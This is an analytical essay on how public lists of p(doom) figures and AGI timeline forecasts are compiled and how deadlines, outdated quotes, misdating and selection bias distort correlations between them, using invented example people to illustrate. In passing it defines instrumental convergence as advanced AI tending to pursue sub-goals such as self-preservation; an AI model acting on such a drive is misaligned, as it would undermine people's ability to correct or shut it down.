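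Liron Shapira, who asks guests for their p(doom) on his podcast *Doom Debates*, says the answer may provide only about one bit of information, namely whether the person is between 10% and 90% or very confident one way or the other. Over a third of his guests don't accept that range. He thinks a debate between Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball became much clearer once Tegmark had given a figure of more than 90% and Ball one of less than 0.1%. But if everyone were between 10% and 90%, he would agree that arguing over 30% or 70% was a waste of time. With ranges replaced by their midpoints, all nine people in the joined table are between 10% and 90%, so their correlation of +0.62 depends entirely on differences that even Shapira, who defends asking the question, considers fairly uninformative.

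A commenter replying to King on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed splitting p(doom) into two figures, the chance of AGI and the chance of doom given AGI. If p(doom) has a deadline, the first figure depends on when the forecaster expects AGI.

### How a deadline creates a correlation

For a catastrophe that only AGI could cause, a rough formula is:

P(doom by year T) ≈ P(AGI by T) × P(doom given AGI)

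The formula assumes that catastrophe follows AGI quickly, if it comes at all. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) treats superintelligence as a "step risk", which rises sharply when the technology arrives, unlike a "state risk" such as an asteroid strike, which builds up for as long as people remain exposed. If catastrophe instead took ten years to follow AGI, AGI in 2033 would add nothing to the risk by 2036, and the formula's estimate would be too high. The formula also assumes that AGI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives.

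Suppose that two people both put the probability of doom given AGI at 20%. One gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2036, and the other gives it a 30% chance. Their p(doom) figures for 2036 are then 18% (0.9 × 20%) and 6%, so the first person seems three times as worried, although they agree about how dangerous AGI is. By 2100, they give AGI a 99% and an 85% chance, so their p(doom) figures are much closer, at 19.8% and 17%.

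A rank correlation would still rank the first person higher for 2100, since 19.8% is more than 17%. But people don't agree exactly about the danger, and over a long period a small disagreement is enough to reverse the order. The second person would need to put the probability of doom given AGI above 60% to have the higher figure for 2036, but only above about 23% for 2100.

Four more invented people show what this does to a correlation.

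| Person | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 | Doom given AGI | Doom by 2036 | Doom by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 90% | 99% | 10% | 9% | 9.9% |
| Gus | 90% | 99% | 40% | 36% | 39.6% |
| Hana | 30% | 85% | 15% | 4.5% | 12.75% |
| Ivo | 30% | 85% | 25% | 7.5% | 21.25% |

Eva and Gus give the same AGI date, and Hana and Ivo share a later one. Opinions about the danger of AGI are unrelated to these dates, because Eva and Gus have the lowest and the highest figures for doom given AGI. The rank correlation between AGI date and probability of doom is −0.89 for doom by 2036 and zero for doom by 2100. A compiler who asked these four people for ten-year figures would therefore find strong support for the common belief, but only because of the ten-year deadline.

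A figure that is conditional on AGI, like Irving's on superintelligence, avoids this effect because the first part of the formula drops out. But such figures can't be compared directly with ten-year ones. If Hana gave her conditional 15% while Eva gave her 9% for 2036, Hana would seem more worried about the next ten years, though she is half as worried as Eva.

Deadlines probably don't explain the positive correlation among the nine people in the joined table. Most of their figures have no stated deadline, and deadlines would push the correlation in the negative direction.

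### Bengio's 20%

If Anyone Builds It quotes Yoshua Bengio's July 2023 estimate of a "20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic." His estimate is an example of the formula. The inputs included the 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a more than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would turn the technology against humanity at scale.

Multiplying these two gives more than 25%, so something else must have lowered the result, perhaps the chance that such an attack fails. Dividing Bengio's 20% p(doom) by his 50% probability of human-level AI within a decade implies a 40% chance of catastrophe if it arrives by then. If he kept that 40%, his p(doom) would be 36% if he thought human-level AI was 90% likely within a decade, and 8% if he thought it was only 20% likely.

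This treats his 20% as covering only AI that arrives within the decade. He didn't give a deadline for the catastrophe, and if he also meant to include later AI, the 40% is too high. Still, his median AGI date of 2033 and his p(doom) of 20% are both based on the same 50%, so a change of mind about timing would change both.

### Whether early AGI is more dangerous

Some people think AGI would be more dangerous if it came sooner, which would link their p(doom) to their AGI date even if the p(doom) had no deadline. McAleese guessed that superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower the risk by about one percentage point. By those estimates, which he calls very uncertain, the risk would be 42% for superintelligence in 2030 and 12% in 2060. He adds that a delay would leave humanity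 exposed for longer to other dangers, such as engineered diseases, so anyone whose p(doom) includes those might see less benefit in waiting.

To find out what someone thinks about this, a pollster has to ask them about several arrival dates. In September 2022, Eli Lifland, posting as elifland in *Forecasting thread* (2022), asked readers of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe if AGI arrived in each of five periods. The medians below are calculated from the answers displayed with the poll, counting Daniel Kokotajlo once because he accidentally voted twice.

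| AGI arrives | Answers | Median risk | Lifland's risk | Lifland's chance of AGI in this period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 39 | 87% | 65% | 1% |
| 2025–2030 | 41 | 74% | 60% | 8% |
| 2030–2040 | 42 | 65% | 55% | 28% |
| 2040–2060 | 40 | 45.5% | 50% | 25% |
| After 2060 | 41 | 34% | 45% | 38% |

The median risk is lower for each later period in which AGI might arrive. Differences in who answered each question don't fully explain this, because 33 of the 35 accounts that answered both the first and last questions gave a lower risk for AGI after 2060 than for AGI before 2025. Kokotajlo's answers fell from 95% to 50%.

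The poll is limited because its respondents chose to take part, and it ran on two forums where worry about AI is common. Lifland also didn't define AGI, as one reader pointed out, so someone who imagined a modest system arriving in 2024 and a much stronger one in 2070 would have been comparing two technologies as well as two dates. Still, a result of 33 out of 35 is one-sided enough to suggest that most of these people believed later AGI would be safer.

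Lifland's figures fall steadily, but his reasons were more mixed. He thought more time would probably help researchers solve alignment through hard technical work, but he was unsure whether it would help governments and companies coordinate. Coordination might even be harder if the leading developers at the time were unconcerned about alignment. He concluded that timing matters "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount".

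His overall p(doom) depends much less on when he expects AGI than on the deadline set for the catastrophe. Multiplying his risk for each period by his chance of AGI arriving then, and adding the results, gives an overall p(doom) of 50.45%. His risk estimates for the separate periods all lie between 45% and 65%, so changing only his AGI dates could not move the total outside that range. But if he had given a p(doom) for 2030, only the first two periods would count, and the result would be about 5%, assuming that catastrophe follows AGI quickly.

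The poll also helps explain why comparing people can hide the belief, shared by almost all of them, that early AGI is worse. For AGI in 2030–2040, individual answers ranged from 3% to 96%. Someone at the bottom of that range who expects AGI in 2030 will have a far lower p(doom) than someone at the top who expects it in 2040, even if both hold that belief. The correlation of −0.25 from the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders has the same limitation, because it compares different people's dates and risks. But everyone gave a risk for the period before 2100, and nobody gave an AGI date later than 2045, so the 2100 deadline probably contributed little to the correlation.

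## Old quotes and changed minds

Everyone in the February 2026 survey gave both numbers at the same time. The public lists mix remarks from different years, so two people may appear to disagree only because one was quoted in 2023 and the other in 2026. More than half of the doom figures in the 39-person encyclopedia table date from 2024 or earlier, and people's opinions can change a lot in that time.

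### How old the figures are

On December 5, 2026, the 39 figures in the table had these dates:

| Year given in the table | Figures |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6 |
| 2024 | 7 |
| 2025 | 11 |
| 2026 | 5 |
| No date | 9 |

The median age of the 30 dated figures was about 21 months, and most of the undated ones are older. Sizzltek's *P(doom)*, the August 2025 copy of the table, cites December 2023 articles for Lina Khan, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the journalist Casey Newton, and Emmett Shear, a former interim head of OpenAI. Elon Musk's and Roman Yampolskiy's figures come from 2024. Including these six and Shane Legg's misdated figure, 21 figures date from 2024 or earlier, up from 14.

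Even the dates in the table can be wrong. The copy cites the same article, Fast Company's *P(doom) is AI's latest apocalypse metric. Here's how to calculate your score* (2023), for both Dan Hendrycks and Jan Leike. The table gives the article's publication date, December 7, for Hendrycks but July 12 for Leike, apparently because somebody swapped the day and the month. Toby Ord's 10% carries the date of an October 2023 news article, but he had published the estimate in a book by 2020.

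News stories can also make old figures look new. In September 2026 Axios repeated Musk's and Dario Amodei's figures without dates, and introduced Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% with "More recently", although he had given the same range in June 2024. A compiler who dated these figures by the article would make all three look current. PauseAI gives no dates for individual people's figures, but the job titles it lists hint at their age. It still describes Khan as the head of the Federal Trade Commission and Yann LeCun as working at Meta.

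### Shane Legg's 2011 estimate

Legg's 5–50% has the largest dating error in the table, because an editor entered the retrieval date instead of the date of the 2011 interview. Marc Andreessen's figure has the same kind of error, with a retrieval date three months after the magazine article was published.

The interviewer asked Legg how likely badly done AI was to cause human extinction. Legg said that it depended on the definitions, and that for extinction within a year of something like human-level AI he would say "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He didn't think anybody had a good estimate. When someone later asked him whether his opinion of the risks had changed since 2011, he replied that he wasn't doing any media. The table therefore shows what he thought fifteen years ago, which may not be what he thinks now.

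His AGI date has hardly changed. In the 2011 interview he gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He also gives 50% by 2028 in his remark in Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*. His row in the joined table would be the same if both numbers came from 2011.

But he may not mean quite the same thing by AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, his 2028 date is for an AI that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which could also match exceptional human achievements, three to six years later. Using the middle of that later range for Legg lowers the nine-person correlation from +0.62 to +0.49.

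All nine AGI dates in the joined table come from remarks made in 2025. Five people have a doom figure dated within about a year of their AGI remark: Emad Mostaque, Amodei, Andrew Critch, Zvi Mowshowitz and Daniel Kokotajlo. Amodei is a doubtful case, because he said 25% in September 2025 but the 10–25% range goes back to 2023. The table doesn't date the doom figures for Musk, Kevin Roose or David Krueger, and Legg gave his doom figure and his AGI date about fourteen years apart.

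| People included | Number | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 9 | +0.62 |
| Without Legg | 8 | +0.62 |
| Without Legg, Musk, Roose and Krueger | 5 | +0.41 |

Removing Legg barely changes the correlation because he is near the middle of both rankings, so a fourteen-year error in a list can have almost no effect on the result. Leaving out the undated figures as well changes the correlation more, but only five people then remain, and the rough 95% interval runs from −0.7 to 0.9.

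### How far AGI dates have moved

The best record of changing AGI dates is in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). It traces the medians of two of the group's forecasters, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, with a quote or an explanation for nearly every change. The table below shows some of these medians. Both men moved their medians a year and a half earlier in the group's April 2026 update, and the last row is calculated by subtracting that amount.

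| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Unknown |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

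Kokotajlo's date has always been earlier than Lifland's, but a list that paired his forecast from early 2020 with Lifland's from 2025 would show his as almost twenty years later. The gap between their dates has also shrunk, from 31 years in 2021 to about four.

Some of the early entries are reconstructions. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and in early 2020 he raised it to 40%. Lifland, who wrote up the record, guessed that these meant medians of about 2070 and 2050. Assuming the same chance every year would give 2061 and 2047. The November 2020 entry is about the "point of no return", so part of the apparent twenty-year change that year may come from a different question. The meaning of the forecasts changed again in August 2026. The group had implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some of its forecasters had been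 assuming there would be none. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they settled on forecasting what would happen if only technical limits slowed progress.

Some of the changes came from new evidence. In April 2026 both men moved their dates earlier after AI coding agents improved faster than they expected. Others came from talking to people. Lifland doesn't remember exactly why he moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, but thinks it was partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines. Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 mainly because of an argument that Lifland was developing with another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic. If two people on a list persuade each other, their new dates aren't independent.

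Kokotajlo's median moved by about three years in 2025 alone. All of his medians that year were earlier than 2035, the date under which Taylor filed Kokotajlo's remark.

| Date used for Kokotajlo among the nine | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 2027, his median in January 2025 | +0.43 |
| 2028, his median from February to April 2025 | +0.56 |
| 2030, his median in November 2025 | +0.60 |
| 2035, as filed by Taylor | +0.62 |

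Legg has kept the same year for well over a decade, but other people predict later dates as time passes. In 2024 Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and in 2025 he said 2026 "for sure", so the wait he predicted stayed roughly the same. Taylor also quotes Victor Taelin, who had offered to bet on AGI by the end of 2025 and then called it more likely than not in 2026.

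### What the newspapers got wrong

Lifland compiled the record because several newspapers had misreported the AI Futures Project's forecasts. In January 2026, the Guardian, the Independent, the Daily Mirror and others wrote about how the group's dates had moved since *AI 2027*. The group says some of the articles wrongly implied that it had been confident about 2027.

Some also confused the mode with the median. The mode is the most likely year. AGI can't arrive in the past but might take many decades, so the median is usually later than the mode. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's mode was 2027 and his median was 2028. The team considered setting the scenario a year later, but decided that rewriting it would take too long and change little.

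Legg described his own forecast in similar terms at the end of 2011. It was a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates, with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. For a curve like this, the median waiting time is:

median = ∛(mode × mean²)

Counting from the start of 2012, the mode is 13 years and the mean is 16, so the median is ∛(13 × 16²), or about 15 years. A list could therefore give the same forecast as 2025 (the mode), 2027 (the median) or 2028 (the mean).

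Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, from 2028 to December 2030. Comparing his old mode with his new median makes the change look like three and a half years. Several newspapers also mistook the dates on the group's website for Kokotajlo's, although they were identified there as based on Lifland's settings. The two men's medians were then four years apart, so confusing them could make the change look larger than it was.

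The group accepted part of the blame because it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new modes very prominently. It has since changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first.

### Changes in p(doom)

Nobody seems to have kept a comparable record of doom figures, but comparing the August 2025 copy of the table with the December 2026 version gives a rough idea. Thirty people appear in both, and 24 of them have the same figure. These are the other six:

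| Person | August 2025 | December 2026 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zvi Mowshowitz | 60% | 70% | A newer interview |
| Vitalik Buterin | c. 10% | 12% | A newer interview |
| Yoshua Bengio | 50% | 20% | A different reading of the same 2023 article |
| Holden Karnofsky | 50% | 10–90% | A different source, from 2022 |
| Elon Musk | c. 10–30% | c. 10–20% | A different reading of the same 2024 article |
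| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% | 99.9–99.999999% | An added post from 2024 |

Only Mowshowitz's and Buterin's figures changed because they had said something new. Bengio's fell sharply because the editors corrected an error. Sizzltek's 50% was Bengio's estimate of the chance of human-level AI within a decade, and the editors later replaced it with his p(doom) from the same article. When Bengio is added to the nine, the correction lowers the correlation from +0.58 to +0.48.

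The 24 unchanged figures don't show that people's opinions are stable, because in many cases there may have been no newer statement for the editors to find. Some new figures differ greatly from the old ones. Hendrycks went from about 20% to over 80% in the two years before December 2023. The 5% listed for the live streamer Destiny comes from a podcast episode in which, according to its title, he raises his p(doom) at the end.

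Mowshowitz changed his mind about both the date and the risk. The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom* (2025) introduces an interview in which he expects AGI slightly later than before but considers the risk greater. His reasons for the higher risk included American policy on selling AI chips to China and the difficulty of aligning models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Neither reason has much to do with when AGI arrives. His increase from 60% to 70% doesn't affect the nine-person correlation, because he ranks sixth by doom probability either way.

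A p(doom) can also change without any change in the person's view of AI. *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, a forum post, attributes most of a recent increase in its writer's estimate to a new method of calculation. The writer had previously lowered the estimate more than tenfold to allow for other considerations, but decided that this adjustment was completely wrong. The writer's estimate is now 42.22%, so the old method would have given roughly 4% or less.

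Scott Alexander's p(doom) stayed the same while his reasoning changed. He said about 20% in April 2025 and again in June 2026, when he set out his opinions in Astral Codex Ten. He first gave that figure before he thought a pause in AI development was realistic, but he now gives a 40% chance that the US and China will agree to a well-designed pause in time. If a pause removed all the danger, his p(doom) would fall to 0.6 × 20%, or 12%.

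He kept his estimate at 20%, partly because he thinks pauses are more likely in worlds where things would have gone well anyway, and partly because a pause mostly delays the danger. He thinks his real figure is a few points above 20% if there is no pause and a few points below once he allows for one, and he rounds both to 20%. He admits he may be too attached to a number that "doesn't sound too high or too low".

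The same post could make him look more worried than before. His 20% is the chance that the first AIs too powerful to stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't eliminate it, he gives a further 30% chance that something else permanently limits humanity's potential, such as a regime with abhorrent values. Counting both as doom gives 20% + 80% × 30%, or 44%. A compiler who used this figure would record a doubling since 2025.

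His AGI dates of 2030 and 2034 refer to different milestones, so they don't show a change in his forecast, and he says he hasn't changed his mind since *AI 2027*. He also says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts, preferring Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's, so his own date may change whenever Lifland's does.

### How uneven updating distorts a correlation

Old quotes add noise to a list, and they can also create a false correlation if opinions in general have shifted but the list has been updated for only some people. Suppose that four invented people, Jo, Kim, Lars and Mia, all bring their AGI dates forward by 20 years and raise their p(doom) by 20 percentage points between 2021 and 2025. The list has new quotes from Jo and Kim but still has the old ones from Lars and Mia.

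| Person | View in 2021 | View in 2025 | Entry in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jo | 2050, 8% | 2030, 28% | 2030, 28% |
| Kim | 2052, 12% | 2032, 32% | 2032, 32% |
| Lars | 2054, 6% | 2034, 26% | 2054, 6% |
| Mia | 2056, 10% | 2036, 30% | 2056, 10% |

The rank correlation between AGI date and p(doom) is zero in both 2021 and 2025, but −0.6 in the list, because the old quotes give later dates and lower doom figures than the new ones. The list's correlation is between −0.6 and −1 whichever two people have the old quotes.

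A few people's opinions did move this way in the early 2020s. Lifland's median went from 2060 in 2021 to 2038 in January 2024, and Hendrycks's p(doom) rose steeply over much of the same period. A list that mixed quotes from before and after such a general shift would tend to support the common belief.

Uneven updating can also hide a real correlation. Suppose four other people all postpone their AGI dates by five years during 2025 but leave their p(doom) unchanged. This time the list has new dates only for Nora and Omar, the two most worried, perhaps because they publish regular updates as Kokotajlo does.

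| Person | p(doom) | Date in early 2025 | Date in late 2025 | Date in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 40% | 2028 | 2033 | 2033 |
| Omar | 30% | 2029 | 2034 | 2034 |
| Pia | 20% | 2030 | 2035 | 2030 |
| Quinn | 10% | 2031 | 2036 | 2031 |

At both times, the people with earlier dates are more worried, and the correlation is −1. In the list it is +0.6.

The first problem affects the joined table less, because all nine AGI dates come from the same year. But Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians moved by several years during 2025, so even remarks from a single year may not be comparable. The doom figures are a bigger concern because they were given at various times between 2011 and 2025.

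### What a careful list would record

At a minimum, a list needs separate columns for the date a person spoke and the date an editor retrieved the source. Those two columns alone would have prevented Legg's error. The list also needs the person's earlier estimates and a note of whether they have recently confirmed the figure. The entries below show how this might look for four people.

| Person | p(doom) | Date spoken | Date retrieved | Earlier value | Still held? |
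|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | 5–50% | May 2011 | May 2025 | None recorded | Unknown |
| Hendrycks | >80% | By December 2023 | Not recorded | About 20%, two years before | Unknown |
| Buterin | 12% | August 2025 | October 2025 | About 10%, November 2023 | Unknown |
| Founder of 15.ai | <1% | September 2026 | Not recorded | Not recorded | Said in September 2026 that it hadn't changed much |

"Unknown" would be the most common entry in the last column, because people rarely announce that they haven't changed their minds. Assuming that anyone who says nothing still holds the same view would make old figures look current. An editor could ask the people on the list once a year whether their views have changed, although Legg's reply suggests that some wouldn't answer.

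With the date of each statement recorded, anyone calculating a correlation could limit it to statements made in the year before a chosen day. This would shorten an already short list, but the remaining numbers would be more comparable. Repeating the calculation for an earlier year would show whether the correlation had changed.

Earlier values could also be used to test the common belief more directly, by checking whether individuals become more worried when they move their AGI dates closer. Among the nine, only Mowshowitz has a documented change in both numbers, and he became more worried while moving his date later.

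## Who speaks in public, and who gets listed

Even if every quote in a list were up to date, the list would include only people who had formed an opinion, stated it in public and come to a compiler's notice. Some people drop out at each step, and those who remain are not a random sample. Their typical AGI date and p(doom) may differ from everyone else's, and the selection can create a correlation between two opinions that are unrelated in the wider group.

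### Who forms a number

People who expect rapid progress in AI are more likely to choose it as a career, and those who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to work on it directly. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* looks for signs of this in the MIRI dataset. The median AGI researcher gave a date about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher in other areas. AGI researchers also made 13 of the 41 statements since 2000, although they were a much smaller group than AI researchers as a whole. AI Impacts concedes that the gap could instead exist because AGI researchers understand better how close the technology is. The two-decade gap is therefore closer to an upper limit on the selection bias than to an estimate of it.

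Many AI experts know little about the arguments behind p(doom). In the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 63% of the AI experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that advanced AI systems would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such concepts. Perhaps the arguments persuade the people who read them, or perhaps only people who are already worried read them. Either way, an unworried expert is less likely to have a p(doom) ready when an interviewer asks.

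Researchers who have no number ready may still think the risk is above zero. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, described in its *FAQ*, the median estimate for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%. The median was also 5% among those who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only about 10% of respondents said the subject particularly interested them, so most of them would probably never have published a figure on their own.

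When a team at University College London asked over 4,000 researchers what one thing about AI worried them most, only 3% named existential risk. Karanam contrasts these results with headlines about AI "doomers" in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* According to Tech Brew (2025), the team thinks that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" drown out a wide range of views. But the 3% is compatible with a median p(doom) of 5%, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation. AI Impacts also points out that the team's response rate was only 4%, compared with 15% for its own survey.

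These surveys provide weak and conflicting evidence on whether people who believe in AGI worry more about it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, safety researchers agreed more than academics did that existing methods can produce AGI (3.57 against 2.40 on a five-point scale), and much less that people overstate catastrophic risks (1.57 against 3.27). In the University College London survey, however, researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to see more benefits than risks. Neither result concerns when AGI will arrive, and the safety researchers numbered only about ten, most of them from a single fellowship program. If the organizer had not invited that program, the first survey would have offered much weaker support for a link.

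### Why early dates get published

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives five reasons to expect early dates to reach the public more often than late ones. One is that people who enter the field tend to be optimistic. Another is that people tend to state opinions they think others don't share. For example, "Homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", although this probably doesn't reflect what most people believe. This tendency alone would favor very late dates as well as very early ones. But someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and a publisher has more reason to print it.

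Late dates can also go unrecorded because nobody thinks to mention them. Suppose ten people write books about life in 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of this century. Only the five who expect it before 2050 will describe it, so someone who collected predictions from these books would find five dates, all before 2050. The fifth reason, a mistake in recording predictions, concerns compilers more than speakers.

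These problems should affect surveys less. Answering takes little effort, participants are usually anonymous, and they normally agree to take part before seeing the questions. AI Impacts, for example, described the topic of its 2023 survey in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", and paid people to respond.

The gap between surveys and public statements can therefore serve as a rough measure of publication bias. When AI Impacts compared surveys with statements by similar groups in the MIRI dataset, the survey medians were between zero and two decades later. It summarizes the gap as roughly a decade, while *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* puts the bias at less than a decade. Both estimates rest on much the same evidence, so their agreement adds little confidence. AI Impacts calls its comparison rough and non-rigorous, and did not try to control for most variables.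 Armstrong and Sotala had found a gap in the same direction, but all their survey data came from 1973, while most of the public statements they used came from recent decades.

Figures published since AI Impacts (2015) gave its reasons suggest a larger gap. In October 2023, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues found that AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. All nine people in the joined table have dates between 2026 and 2035, at least 12 years earlier. But they spoke about two years after the survey, and the researchers' date had moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023 alone. The wording of the question may matter even more. When the same survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was more than 60 years later. These differences are too large to tell how much of the 12-year gap comes from publication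 bias.

### Whether worried people keep quiet

The reasons that favor early dates should also favor high doom figures, since someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone has a motive to speak up. Rob Bensinger suspected the opposite, because the people he talked to at AI safety organizations seemed to him more pessimistic than the public estimates suggested.

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger sent a survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, at organizations including OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI, and 44 replied. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been because of too little technical safety research, and how likely because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answers were 20% and 30%. Michael Aird compared the results with the estimates in his database, and they ranked about fourth highest of some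 15. Aird had expected them to be near the middle, because most of the earlier estimates came from people at the same organizations.

Bensinger offered several explanations. Calling a risk large makes someone sound like a crackpot, rather than like a sober scientist drawing attention to a small risk. Worried people may also fear causing a panic or encouraging a race between developers. People who are optimistic about AI may be optimistic about public debate too, and so see less harm in giving a number. Because so few people had published estimates, chance could also have played a large part, especially if the first to speak happened to be optimists and encouraged others like them.

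Another commenter had noticed this pressure in conversation, and had unintentionally given unusually low probabilities for transformative AI within ten years to people who might be put off by high numbers. Even in an anonymous survey, the commenter felt odd answering 65% when respected colleagues would probably say 10%.

This kind of caution could create a correlation between stated AGI dates and doom probabilities if it affected both. If cautious speakers understate the chances of early AGI and of doom, while blunt speakers report what they think, the blunt speakers will give earlier dates and higher doom figures, even if private opinions on the two questions are unrelated.

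Aird wasn't convinced that fear of publicity explained the survey results. If it did, anonymous surveys should generally give high figures, but three earlier ones had given lower figures than Bensinger's: a 2008 poll at a conference on global catastrophic risks, a large survey of machine learning researchers, and *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, from August 2020. In the 2020 survey, 75 of 135 researchers replied, and their median for an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%. The question included deliberate misuse, so the figure should have been higher than for Bensinger's question about AI systems that don't do what people want, but it was a third as high. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* gives the same group's median as about 5% for the next 50 years, and about 25% if nobody made a directed effort to prevent catastrophe.

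Bensinger's sample explains part of the difference. Among respondents who named their employer, 5 of 27 worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the 2020 survey, and the MIRI staff gave a mean of 80% for his second question. But when he left out MIRI staff and everyone who hadn't named an employer, the median was still 26%. An online discussion before the survey, or knowing that Bensinger considered the risk high, may also have influenced some respondents. The 2020 survey's multiple-choice options may have lowered its estimates, because 14 were below 10% and only two were above 90%. Aird still found the difference confusing.

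Many worried people are in today's lists, whatever discouraged them in 2021. In the 39-person table, 37 people have a usable figure. Their median is about 20%, counting ranges at their midpoints and bounds at their limits. This is four times the median of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, and close to the 25% from the safety leaders surveyed in February 2026. The table also includes journalists, investors and a live streamer, so its high median doesn't come from safety leaders alone.

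People interested in the subject often give high estimates, even when they aren't public figures. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who came to a Harvard event about Soares's book on AI and extinction. Among the 89 attendees whose answers from before and after the event they could match, the median probability given for extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The question assumed that AI development would continue unimpeded, which probably raised the figures, but the attendees had also selected themselves by coming.

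### What executives have to gain

The heads of the largest technology companies often discuss AI risk without giving a number. The journalist Garrison Lovely collected their statements up to December 2024. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called it "overhyped" in 2018. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large AI models, compared the technology to a microwave oven. None of the four is in the 39-person table, and they are presumably less worried than most of the people in it.

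Statements from the heads of specialized AI companies became milder as their companies grew. In 2015 Sam Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By late 2023 he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and a year later he said AGI would come sooner than most people thought but "matter much less". Dario Amodei gave a doom probability of 10–25% in October 2023. When an interviewer asked again in November 2024, he replied that he had never liked the term and that the last thing anyone wanted was to slow progress down. But in September 2025 he gave a figure of 25%, the top of his earlier range.

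Some critics think executives exaggerate the danger. Talk of extinction makes a product sound powerful, which may attract investors, and can distract from harms that AI already causes. One commenter on Lovely's work thought Altman's record was consistent with talking up the risk to win support for OpenAI, then playing it down once safety got in the way of profit. Evan Hubinger's figure drew similar suspicion in September 2026.

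Lovely thinks executives face more pressure to play down the risk than to exaggerate it. He argues that if fear helped to sell AI, the heads of the biggest companies would be spreading it, but in late 2024 Elon Musk was the only one of them who explicitly called AI an existential risk. Most of the industry wants to avoid regulation, and Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules. An employee at a leading AI company told Lovely that executives' private concern was usually genuine.

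That employee wasn't neutral, and Lovely's argument about the biggest companies doesn't settle what a young company seeking money and attention might gain from fear. Huang may also just not be worried. But a growing incentive to reassure people explains the changes in Altman's and Amodei's statements more easily than an incentive to frighten them does, unless both men really had become less worried.

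The incentives for dates are different. According to a 2024 news report that Lovely quotes, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI's board decided that AGI had arrived, which gave OpenAI a reason to declare it early. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* considers company leaders too optimistic about dates, though perhaps by only a few years. It doesn't dismiss their predictions, because they know the most about upcoming systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress.

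An executive with reasons to give an early AGI date and a reassuring p(doom) would fall in the same part of the joined table as the four company founders. Such incentives are one possible explanation for the difference between the founders and the four people known for their work on AI risk.

### Whom compilers notice

At least four figures in the 39-person table come from interviews by one podcaster, Liron Shapira. They include 5% for the live streamer Destiny, 12% for Vitalik Buterin, and 85% each for Andrew Critch and David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who formerly led a safety team at Anthropic. Shapira clearly also invites people who don't expect doom, but his interviews supplied two of the table's seven figures of 80% or more, and the table's only source for Critch's figure is one of those interviews. Removing Critch raises the nine-person correlation, so Shapira's choice of guests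 affects that result.

Lists can also attract statements. Roman Yampolskiy's highest figure, 99.999999%, comes from a post on X in which he linked to PauseAI's list.

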